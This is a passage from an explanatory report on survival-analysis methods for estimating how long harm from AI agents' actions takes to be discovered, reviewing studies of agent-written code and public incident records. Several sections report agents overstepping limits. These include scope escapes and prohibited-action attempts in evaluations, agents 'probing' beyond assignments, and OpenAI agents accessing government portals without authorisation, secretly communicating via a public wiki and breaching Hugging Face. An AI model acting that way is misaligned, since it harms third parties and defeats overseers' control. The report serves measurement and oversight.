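As before, *n* is the size of the risk set and *d* is the number of discoveries. *G*ⱼ is the sum of *e*/(*n*(*n* − *e*)) over all earlier event days, where *e* is the total number of discoveries and competing events on each day.

The fraction in square brackets is close to 1/*d*ⱼ, so with 20 discoveries on each of the three days, each term is uncertain by about 22% of its size. The largest term, the 3.8 points from day 70, therefore has the largest error. It contributes more than half of the total variance, although day 70 had only a third of the discoveries.

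| Day | Open actions just before | Added by one discovery | Estimate so far | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.10 points | 2.0% | 0.4 points | 1.3%–3.0% |
| 40 | 500 | 0.14 points | 4.7% | 0.7 points | 3.4%–6.3% |
| 70 | 200 | 0.19 points | 8.5% | 1.1 points | 6.6%–10.8% |

The intervals are slightly lopsided because they are calculated on a transformed scale, log(−log *F*), and then converted back. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the estimate itself can give a negative lower limit when discoveries are few. In simulations with 50 to 200 subjects per group, Chen and colleagues found that tests using this transformation and Gaynor's variance had false-alarm rates close to the intended 5%.

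If the operator had followed all 1,000 actions for 90 days and found the same 8.5%, the standard error would have been 0.9 percentage points instead of 1.1. The file, which includes 260 short records, gives about as precise an estimate as 660 complete records would.

Late estimates can be much less stable than this. Suppose observation of another 180 actions had ended on day 60, leaving 20 under observation on day 70, and people discovered harm from two of them that day. The hazard would still be 10% and the estimate still 8.5%, but the interval would be 4.3% to 14.6%. One more discovery that day would raise the estimate by 1.9 percentage points.

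### Show how many actions are left

The curve alone doesn't show how precise the estimate is, because a step based on two discoveries among 20 actions looks the same as one based on 20 among 200. Morris, Jarvis and colleagues (2019), in *Proposals on Kaplan–Meier plots in medical research*, worry that readers put too much weight on the right-hand end of survival curves, where differences are more likely to be due to chance. They checked the plots from 50 trials in four leading medical journals. Of these, 47 had a table of the number at risk, but only five showed confidence intervals.

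Morris and colleagues also asked 1,274 people, mostly statisticians and clinicians, about possible improvements. A table that also counts events and censored patients was the favourite way to show who was left, and 83% found it more useful than the standard table. Confidence intervals were the favourite way to show uncertainty. An operator should print both with every curve. For the 1,000 actions, the table would be:

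| Day | Open | Harm discovered | Rolled back | Account closed | Observation ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 980 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 500 | 20 | 300 | 0 | 180 |
| 55 | 280 | 40 | 300 | 200 | 180 |
| 75 | 180 | 60 | 300 | 200 | 260 |

Zabor, Pennell and Patil (2026) suggest considering whether to cut off a curve once fewer than about five patients remain at risk in any group (*Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies*).

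The table is useful even next to a confidence interval, because the usual interval can stay narrow when few actions remain under observation. Fay, Mateja and Grieco (2026), in *Comparing Two Survival Functions at a Fixed Timepoint*, point out that the standard variance formula for Kaplan–Meier changes only when the estimate changes, so the interval doesn't widen if censoring removes most of the remaining subjects between two events. Gaynor's formula has the same weakness after the last discovery. If observation of 170 of the last 180 actions had ended on day 75, the interval for day 90 would still be 6.6% to 10.8%, although only ten actions would have been under observation for the last two weeks.

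### When nobody has discovered any harm

The standard formulas fail when there are no events, because they then show no uncertainty. In one of Fay and colleagues' examples, all 20 vaccinated catfish survived a parasite and all 20 unvaccinated ones died. The standard 95% interval for the difference in survival starts and ends at 100 percentage points, even though the experiment had only 40 fish. Similarly, an operator with no discoveries would get an estimate of 0% with a standard error of zero.

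A better method is to ask how high the true risk could be without making an empty record implausible. If each of *n* independent actions has a probability *p* of leading to a discovery, the probability of no discoveries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives an upper 95% limit of

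1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 1,000 actions, the limit is 0.3%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is close to 3/*n* unless *n* is small. This approximation is called the *rule of three*. By this rule, an operator who wants to rule out a risk above 0.1% needs about 3,000 actions without a discovery.

The 0.3% applies only if the operator knows the outcome of every action at 90 days. In the invented data, only 200 actions were open on day 70. If nobody had discovered harm that day, the upper limit for that day's hazard would have been 3/200, or 1.5%. The 0.3% also covers only discovered harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" reported to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If people discover only half of the harms within 90 days, the upper limit for harm itself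 doubles to 0.6%.

Small groups of actions have much higher limits. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety staff can apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 40 of the 1,000 actions were payments, the limit for payments would be about 7%. Forty payments are too few to rule out a fairly high risk, so the higher limit isn't evidence that payments are riskier than other actions.

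### Actions from the same account

The calculations so far treat the 1,000 actions as independent. But actions in the same account may share a user, permissions and a badly worded instruction, and one customer who reads every statement may find all the mistakes in an account at once.

The *within-account correlation* measures how alike such actions are. It is 0 if the outcome of one action gives no information about the others in its account, and 1 if all the actions in an account always have the same outcome. With *m* actions in each account and a correlation of *r*, the variance of a simple proportion is larger by a factor of

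1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*,

which survey statisticians call the *design effect*. Dividing the number of actions by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent actions that would be equally informative.

Suppose the 1,000 actions come from 50 accounts with 20 actions each, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the effective sample size is about 345. With no discoveries, the upper limit is 3/345, or about 0.9%.

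| Within-account correlation | Effective sample size | Upper limit with no discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 840 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

These limits are approximate, because the correlation alone doesn't determine how likely a record with no discoveries is. If each account has its own risk and those risks follow a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.1 gives a limit of about 0.55%, so 0.9% is the more cautious figure. The operator also can't estimate the correlation from a record with no discoveries, and has to take it from earlier data or try several values.

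Correlation reduces precision more when the actions are spread unevenly across accounts. If one account had 412 of the actions and the other 49 had 12 each, the same correlation of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to about 54 and raise the limit to nearly 6%.

Dependence between actions also widens the interval around the 8.5%. With 20 actions per account and a correlation of 0.1, the interval would run from roughly 5.4% to 12.6%, instead of from 6.6% to 10.8%. Dependence weakens comparisons between safeguards too. If each account used only one safeguard and the correlation were the same, safeguard B's shortfall of 20 discoveries would happen by chance in about 7% of comparisons, instead of 0.2%.

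### How clustering changed the result for Devin

Rahman and colleagues used real data from AI agents to measure the effect of dependence. Their 854,139 lines came from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, each holding one project's code and its history. Of the pull requests, 1,470 were attributed to agents and 1,332 to people. As before, a changed or deleted line was not necessarily harmful.

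Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses that differed in how they tracked lines, what they counted as one unit and which code they compared. In 22 of these, they compared code by Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming tasks, with human code from all the repositories. They then calculated the uncertainty of each result in three ways.

| What the calculation treats as independent | Devin's code changed sooner | No clear difference | Devin's code changed later |
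|---|---|---|---|
| Each line or block of lines | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Each pull request | 9 | 13 | 0 |
| Each repository | 3 | 18 | 1 |

The data and the estimated differences are the same in all three rows. When lines are treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses show that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. *Clustering* the standard errors by repository, which allows lines in the same repository to be related in any way, leaves only three. To see how many such results chance would produce, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the agent and human labels among the pull requests 500 times. In 35% of the shuffles, at least three analyses showed that code labelled as Devin's changed sooner.

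In one analysis that counted every line once, Devin's lines changed at 0.90 times the rate of human lines. The 95% interval was 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when standard errors were clustered by repository. Clustering made the standard error nearly 50 times as large, so the roughly 466,000 lines in this comparison were about as informative as 200 independent lines.

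A single pull request had 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and few of them changed. Without it, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.42.

Some differences remain after clustering. For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the number of analyses in which agent code changed later than human code fell from 21 of 22 to 13. Shuffled labels produced that many less than 1% of the time.

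The study found no clear difference between how long Devin's code and human code last, but this is not evidence that they last equally long, because only 31 repositories contained both. Comparisons within those repositories could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

### Resampling whole accounts

An operator with some discoveries doesn't need to guess the correlation. It can use a *cluster bootstrap*, which repeats the estimate on many artificial samples:

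1. Draw 50 accounts at random from the 50 in the file, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the actions of every account drawn, with their dates and endings.
3. Calculate the Aalen–Johansen estimate for this sample.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least 500 times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

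Drawing single actions instead of whole accounts would separate related actions and make the interval too narrow. If several accounts belong to one company and share settings, the operator should draw whole companies.

The method needs a reasonable number of clusters. Rahman and colleagues used it with repositories as the clusters to compare each agent's code with human code from the same projects. For Copilot, with 53 shared repositories, the ratio was 0.65 and the interval 0.46 to 0.95. Cursor's ratio was lower, at 0.38, but with only 16 shared repositories its interval ran from 0.15 to 3.70. The number-at-risk table should therefore also count accounts, since the 200 actions open on day 70 could belong to three customers.

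The bootstrap doesn't help when no harms have been discovered, because every artificial sample would also have none. The operator then has to use the rule of three with an effective sample size.

### One cause behind many harms

Resampling accounts assumes that the accounts are independent, but they may all run the same model with the same configuration. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent delete one wrong file in each of the 50 accounts, people discover all 50 deletions, and nothing else goes wrong. Every artificial sample then has a discovery rate of 5%, and the 95% interval runs from 5% to 5%. But a single update caused all 50 deletions, and the next update might cause no harm or ten times as much.

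That interval describes how the estimate would vary if the same faulty update had reached other customers. To predict the harm from future updates, the operator needs data from several updates and should resample whole updates, because data from only one can't show how much updates differ. The same applies when the record contains no harm. By Carter and Woolson's formula, one update without harm gives an upper limit of 95% for the share of updates that cause harm, however many actions the agent carried out under it.

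Staff should therefore record the cause of each discovered harm and report the number of separate causes next to the number of harms. Sixty harms from 40 unrelated mistakes are a much better basis for a forecast than 60 harms from one bad setting. If the operator has already corrected that setting, the 8.5% estimate no longer applies to the agent in use.

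## What have survival studies of AI agents found?

The first survival studies of AI agents do not directly measure the time until harm is discovered. Studies of merged code come closest, because they follow an agent's work after it has taken effect and record when somebody changes it. Other studies follow an agent only during a run and stop when it finishes, gives up or oversteps its task, before any wait for discovery begins.

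### Bug fixes in 182 projects

Xia and Miller's study is the closest to the methods described so far because it treats different kinds of later change as competing events. They started with 2,860 public software projects that had contributions from coding agents. Most had too little agent activity to study, and 182 remained after exclusions. They then followed the lines that agents and people added to these projects between 1 May 2025 and 31 May 2026.

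Lines that were unchanged at the end of the study were right-censored. For the others, Xia and Miller identified the commit that first changed or deleted the line and classified the commit's purpose. The purposes compete because a line can have only one first change, so if a developer rewrites it to add a feature, its first change can no longer be a bug fix.

Rules classified the commits based on the types of file changed and the wording of the commit message, and a language model classified those for which the rules gave no clear answer. Corrective changes are bug fixes, security fixes and reversals of earlier changes. Other changes include new features, refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), formatting, and management work such as releases and build settings.

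By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. That is 13 extra lines in every 1,000. The regression results compare agent and human lines within the same project and allow for the role of the file:

| Type of later change | Model | Ratio, agent to human | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | Cox | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Corrective | Cox, cause-specific | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
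| Corrective | Fine–Gray | 1.46 | 1.02–2.08 |
| Bug fix | Fine–Gray | 1.45 | 1.02–2.07 |
| Formatting | Fine–Gray | 0.48 | 0.33–0.68 |
| Management | Fine–Gray | 0.39 | 0.25–0.60 |

The two ratios for corrective changes are almost the same, unlike those for safeguards A and B. A Fine–Gray model keeps lines in the risk set after they change for another reason, which makes the two ratios differ only if such changes are much more common in one group. Here, lines written by agents and humans in the same project changed at similar overall rates.

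For all changes combined, there was no clear difference between agent and human lines, but the interval is wide. It is compatible with agent lines changing anywhere from 15% less often to 45% more often than human lines. Agent lines were younger on average and had had less time to change, so the raw shares of lines still unchanged at the end, 75.8% for agents and 65.6% for humans, favor the agents misleadingly. The simple count of 60 discoveries among 1,000 actions has the same flaw.

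The statistical evidence for the corrective result is fairly weak. The Fine–Gray interval implies a p-value of about 0.04, and Xia and Miller fitted a Fine–Gray model for each of five classes of change and 13 narrower purposes. After a standard correction for testing five classes, the corrective ratio would no longer be significant. The lower ratios for formatting and management would easily remain significant.

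Projects also varied widely around the average. In 177 projects with enough data, agent code changed sooner relative to human code where people merged more pull requests without review. The agent-to-human ratio was about 6% higher for each extra ten percentage points of unreviewed merges. Reviewers may be catching problems before the merge, but projects that skip reviews probably differ in other ways too. The six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6% of the variation.

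Xia and Miller also looked at whole projects month by month. When agents had written ten percentage points more of a project's code, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. The increase was similar when Xia and Miller counted only commits by people, so people did some of the extra repair work.

### Why a bug fix is only a proxy for discovered harm

A fix comes after the discovery of the bug, and it doesn't show that the bug had harmed anyone. A developer may correct a mistake the day after the merge, before any user has run the code.

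Many bugs also go unfixed. *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs that coding agents report in existing software, judged 85% of the reports valid. It estimates that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least a decade. The agents tended to report logic errors that make results subtly wrong, whereas the maintainers mostly fixed visible failures and departures from documented behaviour. So a line of code that has gone 180 days without a bug fix may still be defective, especially if the defect is one users don't notice.

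Rewriting code for another reason can remove a defect that nobody has noticed. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), a study of 302,600 code changes by AI tools, describes a Microsoft project in which GitHub Copilot added a database query that could have let an attacker insert commands. The flaw remained for several weeks, until the maintainer refactored the code and removed it. If the maintainer never noticed the flaw, the refactoring was a competing event that erased the evidence. Under Xia and Miller's scheme, a commit labelled as refactoring would count as preventive rather than corrective change.

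An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that by day 180 people had rewritten 20% of agent lines and 30% of human lines for reasons other than fixing bugs, and that a tenth of those rewritten lines had contained an unnoticed defect. Adding these hidden defects to the bug fixes gives 6.0% for agent lines and 5.7% for human lines, which narrows the gap from 1.3 points to 0.3. If people had rewritten 20% of both, the totals would be 6.0% and 4.7%, and the gap would stay at 1.3 points. The raw shares of changed lines look more like the first case, but the within-project ratio of 1.11 looks more like the second.

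Counting the defects that remain doesn't solve the problem. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* ran automatic scanners on the code before and after each change and then on the latest version of each project. Of 464,900 problems that AI tools had introduced, 22.7% were still there. This figure combines problems of very different ages, and it does not distinguish a deliberate repair from an accidental one. The age groups are also puzzling, because 21.3% of problems less than three months old remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. Either most removals happen within weeks or the older problems were different to begin with. (Most of the problems were minor faults of style or structure, so their removal says little about harm in any case.)

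Bug fixes can also change harmless lines. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which up to 15% of bug fixes also contained unrelated changes. Some fixes may also just continue unfinished work. Rahman and colleagues compared 20 cases in which the agent Devin changed its own code with the descriptions of the original pull requests. In 14 of them, Devin was continuing the same task or a series of similar ones. For Copilot, the number was 6 of 20. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines, so the agents' corrective rate could be inflated if those agents were also continuing earlier tasks.

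A higher rate of bug fixes could also mean that people find bugs in agent code faster, even if there are no more of them. Xia and Miller ran security scanners on each change when it was made. Per line of source code, agent contributions introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings as human ones and 1.51 times as many severe warnings. These counts do not depend on anyone finding a bug later, so they support the view that agent code contains somewhat more defects. But the scanners detect only certain kinds of weakness, and some of their warnings are false.

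One source of error probably works in the other direction and tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are. Xia and Miller would count code as human-written if someone pasted it in from a chatbot, or otherwise used AI without leaving a trace in the commit.

### The same design on other data

Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data, the pull requests from 215 projects described earlier. Like Xia and Miller, they pooled all the agents, counted lines and compared code within projects.

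| Outcome | Xia and Miller | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1.11 | 0.92 (*p* = 0.68) |
| Corrective change, labels mainly from keywords | 1.49 | 0.68 (*p* = 0.22) |
| Corrective change, labels from language models | — | 1.37 (*p* = 0.14) |

The null result for all changes held up. It doesn't depend on how commits are labelled, because any change to a line counts. For corrective changes, labelling the same commits in two ways gave one ratio above 1 and one below, and neither was significant.

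Keyword rules label a commit as corrective if its message contains a word such as "fix", even when the commit fixes only the formatting. In one example from Rahman and colleagues, a commit described as a fix restyled 128 lines of Devin's code. In 584 cases, the keyword rules labeled a commit corrective when all three language models agreed on another class, either adaptive or perfective. The opposite happened in 57 cases.

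To find out which labels to trust, the researchers classified 618 commits by hand. They measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The keyword rules had a kappa of 0.38, and the language models, alone or combined, had 0.69 to 0.72. Two people labelling the same commits had a kappa of 0.68. The estimate of 1.37 from the language models' labels therefore deserves more weight than the estimate of 0.68 from the keyword rules, and it is close to Xia and Miller's 1.49.

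The repeat analysis does not refute the original. The p-values imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.90 to 2.08 around the estimate of 1.37, which includes both 1 and 1.49. Xia and Miller's own labels agreed much better with hand labels (kappa of 0.94), but that check used only 100 commits and one person's judgement. The two studies also cover different projects and periods.

Labelling errors matter so much because bug fixes are rare compared with other changes. If 20% of lines change for other reasons, mislabelling 5% of those changes as bug fixes adds one percentage point to the cumulative incidence of bug fixes, and the gap between agent and human lines was only 1.3 points. An operator that uses keywords to find harm in support tickets could make the same error, so it should check its result with a second labelling method.

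Rahman and colleagues also measured what share of the commits that changed each kind of code were corrective. After they adjusted the language models' labels for known errors, the share was about 24% for both agent and human code. This measure counts commits instead of lines and ignores how long each line was at risk, so the result doesn't directly contradict a higher corrective *rate*. But it makes the evidence for a difference weaker than Xia and Miller's ratio suggests.

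### Real discovery dates, but no risk set

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a single personal-assistant system and, unlike the code studies, recorded how long failures took to discover and how they were found. It documented 22 failures that had gone unnoticed while every automatic check passed. The delays before discovery ranged from 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures.

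These delays can't be used to estimate cumulative incidence. Wu included a failure only after somebody had found it and written a full analysis, so failures that were still unnoticed are missing. The study also doesn't count actions that went well, so it has no risk set. The system had been in use only since early March 2026 and the last failure in the study dates from 2 June, so a delay of four months could not have appeared. The true delays are probably longer on average than the recorded ones.

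Some of the failures were jobs that did not run or messages with false information, and not all of these are executed actions in the sense used here. Still, the study shows that discovery can be delayed by weeks, and that an operator who relies only on automatic alarms could miss most of the harm.

### Behaviour during a run

In the studies of agents' runs, researchers can see the outcome in a log almost as soon as it happens. The methods in these studies estimate when an agent is likely to do something, rather than how long it takes to discover harm.

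*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger reward at the end. Across 84,540 runs with eight older models, agents took the small reward in about one in six. The risk of taking the small reward was highest at the start, and 6.2% of agents took it at the first opportunity.

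This survival analysis has a single type of event. Every valid run either ended with the small reward or lasted all 20 steps, so there were no competing events and no early censoring. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate therefore equals the simple share of runs that had taken the reward by a given step. The hazard model was still useful for comparing conditions. Telling an agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of taking the reward at a given step by 8.65.

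Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, borrowed the design of long-running health studies. They gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and recorded whether each agent opened files it didn't need ("curiosity") and whether it went beyond its assignment ("probing"). An agent's odds of probing were 1.96 times as high (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55) if it had been curious earlier in the task. In a second group of 106 agents, those that had checked their data more often in previous tasks gave fewer wrong answers in the next one.

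No agent in either group dropped out, so Jiang and Colditz didn't have to deal with censoring. They measured an agent's "work life" in tasks completed, not days. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed at 17% to 19%. The link between curiosity and probing need not be causal, since an agent's earlier choices could affect both. An operator could copy the design to look for warning signs in an agent's behaviour, but would need separate data on how long people take to notice any harm.

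### Competing hazards within a budget

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models competing events within a run, which is divided into attempts. Each attempt can end the run in one of three main ways: the agent completes the task as approved, stops safely, or causes an effect outside its approved limits, which Bouke calls a scope escape. A run that uses up its budget of attempts without any of these endings is right-censored.

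If *e* is the chance of an escape at each attempt, *h* is the chance of any ending, and both stay constant, the cumulative incidence of escape within *B* attempts is

(*e*/*h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*B*).

This is the earlier formula for constant hazards, with attempts in place of continuous time. Suppose escape and completion each have a 1% chance per attempt and the agent never stops safely. With a budget of ten attempts, 9% of runs end in escape, 9% end in completion, and 82% use up the budget.

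Many evaluations would count the 82% as failures without showing whether those agents stopped or ran out of attempts. If they ran out, doubling the budget would raise the share of escapes to about 17%. If they had all stopped safely, a larger budget would leave it at 9%. The simple share is a correct estimate for a budget of ten attempts, because no run is censored before then, but it can't be used to predict the share under a different budget.

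Bouke also splits the escape hazard into two factors: the chance that an agent attempts something outside its limits and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. In one study Bouke cites, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%. An evaluation that recorded only completed actions would have missed half the runs with an attempt, and its result would depend heavily on how well the test environment blocked attempts.

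To see whether published work contains the necessary data, Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026.

| What the evaluation recorded or released | Number of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a breach of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a full outcome | 26 |
| Both of these as full outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts separately from successful ones, at least in part | 23 |
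| Exhausted budgets separately from failures, at least in part | 20 |
| Step-by-step records of runs, at least in part | 26 |
| Everything needed to estimate the model | 0 |

Seventy-nine evaluations did not distinguish running out of budget from failing. (For the other three, the question didn't apply or Bouke couldn't determine the answer.) The evaluations also used 17 units for an attempt, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, so a 1% hazard in one may mean something different in another. The evaluation that came closest to meeting all the conditions released 840 complete runs and identified those that ran out of budget, but it did not record safe stopping as an outcome.

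The exact counts are uncertain. The 79 include any evaluation that didn't mention exhausted budgets, although its researchers may have kept the data. When a second person checked a sample of 30 evaluations, the two agreed only 73% to 77% of the time on whether an evaluation separated exhausted budgets, separated blocked attempts or released its records. Bouke also chose the questions to suit the model. But the main finding is fairly safe, because no evaluation would meet every condition even if all the unclear answers were favourable.

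The audit concerns missing data, and Bouke does not estimate escape hazards for any real agent. The model also does not cover what happens between an escape and its discovery. An operator could measure the time to discovery from the moment of escape.

### A falling hazard can come from mixing

Several of these studies report that events are most common early on. Agents in the reward experiment were most likely to give in at the first step, and bug fixes to both agent and human code came fastest in the first few weeks. This pattern does not by itself show that an action becomes safer the longer it goes without a problem.

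The same pattern can appear even when no action becomes safer. Suppose 500 actions have a discovery hazard of 10% a day and another 500 have a hazard of 1%, with no censoring or competing events. On the first day, the pooled hazard is 5.5%. After 30 days, about 21 of the first group and 370 of the second remain in the risk set, and the pooled hazard is 1.5%. It has fallen because most of the higher-hazard actions have left the risk set, although no individual hazard has changed.

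In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) applies this point to a common measure of AI progress, which plots an agent's success rate against the time people need for each task. Some researchers have fitted survival curves to such data and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Zhao proves that a common form of curve is equally compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task, depending on how difficulty varies across tasks. Adding more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not show which way the hazard moves.

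Running each task twice provides further information. If a task has a constant failure hazard *λ*, the chance of surviving *t* minutes is exp(−*λt*). The chance that two independent runs both survive *t* minutes is exp(−2*λt*), the same as the chance that one run survives 2*t* minutes. This equality holds for every *λ*, so it also holds for a mixture of tasks, as long as difficulty is unrelated to length.

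For example, suppose agents succeed in 60% of single runs on 30-minute tasks and 40% on 60-minute tasks. If the hazard within each task were constant, two runs on the same 30-minute task would both succeed 40% of the time. A higher rate, such as 50%, would mean that the hazard rises over at least part of a task's length, and a lower rate, such as 38%, would mean that it falls over at least part.

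Zhao applied this test to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard. In an earlier release of the data, comparisons between separate batches of runs suggested a rising hazard for five leading models. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that a long task behaves like a short task that continues for longer, which METR's data can't confirm.

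With competing events, mixing safer and riskier actions can also make the pooled hazard rise, if rollbacks remove mostly the safer ones, as in Tsiatis's example. The increase from 2% to 10% in the invented data could therefore come from which actions were rolled back. An operator can't repeat the same payment to measure how long mistakes take to discover, but it can estimate separate hazards for payments, file edits and messages. If the hazard is flat within each type and changes only in the pooled data, the mix of actions is the likely cause.

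## Can public incident reports supply the delay data?

The operator of a new agent has few discovered harms to learn from, so it may want to use delay data from public records. Several databases collect cases of harm by AI systems, and many of the cases have separate dates for the harm and the report. An analyst can use these dates to estimate how long it took for harms to be reported, but has to correct for harms that haven't been reported yet. Even with that correction, the reports can't be used to estimate the risk per action.

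### Why the long delays are missing

A harm enters a public database only after someone has discovered and reported it. So a harm from two months ago is in today's database only if it was discovered and reported within those two months. Statisticians call this *right truncation*, and it also affects Wu's 22 failures.

Suppose agents cause 100 harms on the first day of every month, starting on 1 January. Half of the harms come to light after two weeks and the other half after seven months. On 30 June, 600 harms have happened, but the database contains only 300, all with a two-week delay, and no sign of the other 300.

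By 31 December the database has 850 records. Of these, 600 have the short delay and 250, from January to May, have the long one. Long delays make up 29% of the records, although their true share is 50%. The database has 100 harms for each month up to May but only 50 for each later month, so the agents appear to cause half as many harms from June.

Right censoring loses less information because the undiscovered cases are still in the data. Suppose the first 600 harms came from 10,000 logged actions, with no rollbacks or account closures. On 30 June, the log has 300 discoveries and 9,700 actions without a discovery. The estimated probability of discovery is correctly 3% after two weeks and stays there until the records end at about six months. An analyst with only the database would conclude that people discover every harm within two weeks.

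### How long real incidents took to surface

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Bouke gives 11 August as the date of detection and 24 September as the date of disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) describes the steps in between, drawing on reporting by the Guardian and TechCrunch.

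| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | OpenAI detected the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 24 September | The public learned of it | 98 |

The delay is 54 days if measured to OpenAI's discovery, 85 days to the agency's and 98 days to the public's. A database compiled from news reports may contain only the 98-day figure.

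The count of incidents for June also grew after the first disclosure. On 24 September, *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (CNA, 2026) covered one portal. By 29 September, OpenAI had named four agencies that its models accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). By 10 October, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) had reported a sixth government site, though that access may not date from June.

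OpenAI's agents began unauthorised activity on a German programming wiki on 24 May. According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a moderator noticed on 2 June, after nine days, and the public learned on 4 September, after 103 days. The moderator removed the posts as spam and may not have known that AI agents were responsible. Damage can be noticed on one date and traced to an agent on another, and a database of AI incidents needs the date it was traced.

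OpenAI did not say when it had learned of the activity, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), but unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The outside researchers who found the posts think OpenAI's staff probably learned of them around the time the activity stopped, which Willison dates to 22 June. The company's delay was therefore probably between one and three months. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

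Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two. A similar deadline in the Australian case could have shortened the 30 days between detection and the email, but not the 54 days before detection.

Researchers can also mistake an early alert for a discovery. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI discovered the attack on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Using the alert date would put the discovery 22 days earlier, before anyone had recognised the harm.

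### A median gap of 117 days

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, combined from three public databases to compare them with companies' disclosures to investors. The records date the start of the harm in 4,276 cases. Where both dates are known, the database date follows the start of the harm by a median of 117 days, and the middle half of the gaps runs from 5 to 485 days.

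More than half of these gaps are longer than the 90 days of follow-up in the invented data, and about a quarter are longer than 16 months. If harms from agents' actions took as long to discover, an operator that stopped monitoring after 90 days would miss most of them.

But the 117 days cover more than the time to discovery, because they include any time between someone noticing the harm and the date in the database, which often depends on news coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues also placed harms dated only to a month or year on the first day of that period, which makes some gaps too long. Right truncation biases the figure downward, because a harm from August 2026 could be in the data only if its gap was about a month or less. Growth in the number of incidents increases this bias, because it makes a larger share of them recent.

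The sample also isn't limited to agents. Malicious use of AI, such as deepfake scams, accounts for 43% of the incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases miss harms that the media don't cover and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Company filings also omit most incidents, with only 33 reported out of the 1,901 that involved companies with suitable filings.

### Working backwards from the longest delay

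An analyst can correct for right truncation with *reverse-time estimation*. Lagakos and colleagues published the method in 1988 for data on people infected with HIV through blood transfusions. The data included only people who had already developed AIDS, so recent infections with long incubation periods were missing.

The analyst starts with the longest recorded delay and works down. For each delay *u*, the comparison includes only harms that happened at least *u* before the database's cutoff date and whose delay was *u* or less. If *n*ᵤ records meet both conditions and *d*ᵤ of them have a delay of exactly *u*, then

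Pr(delay ≤ *x*) = the product of (1 − *d*ᵤ/*n*ᵤ) over every recorded delay *u* longer than *x*.

This is the Kaplan–Meier product computed in reverse time, which turns right truncation into delayed entry. Each record therefore joins the risk set only at the longest delay it could have had and still been included in the data.

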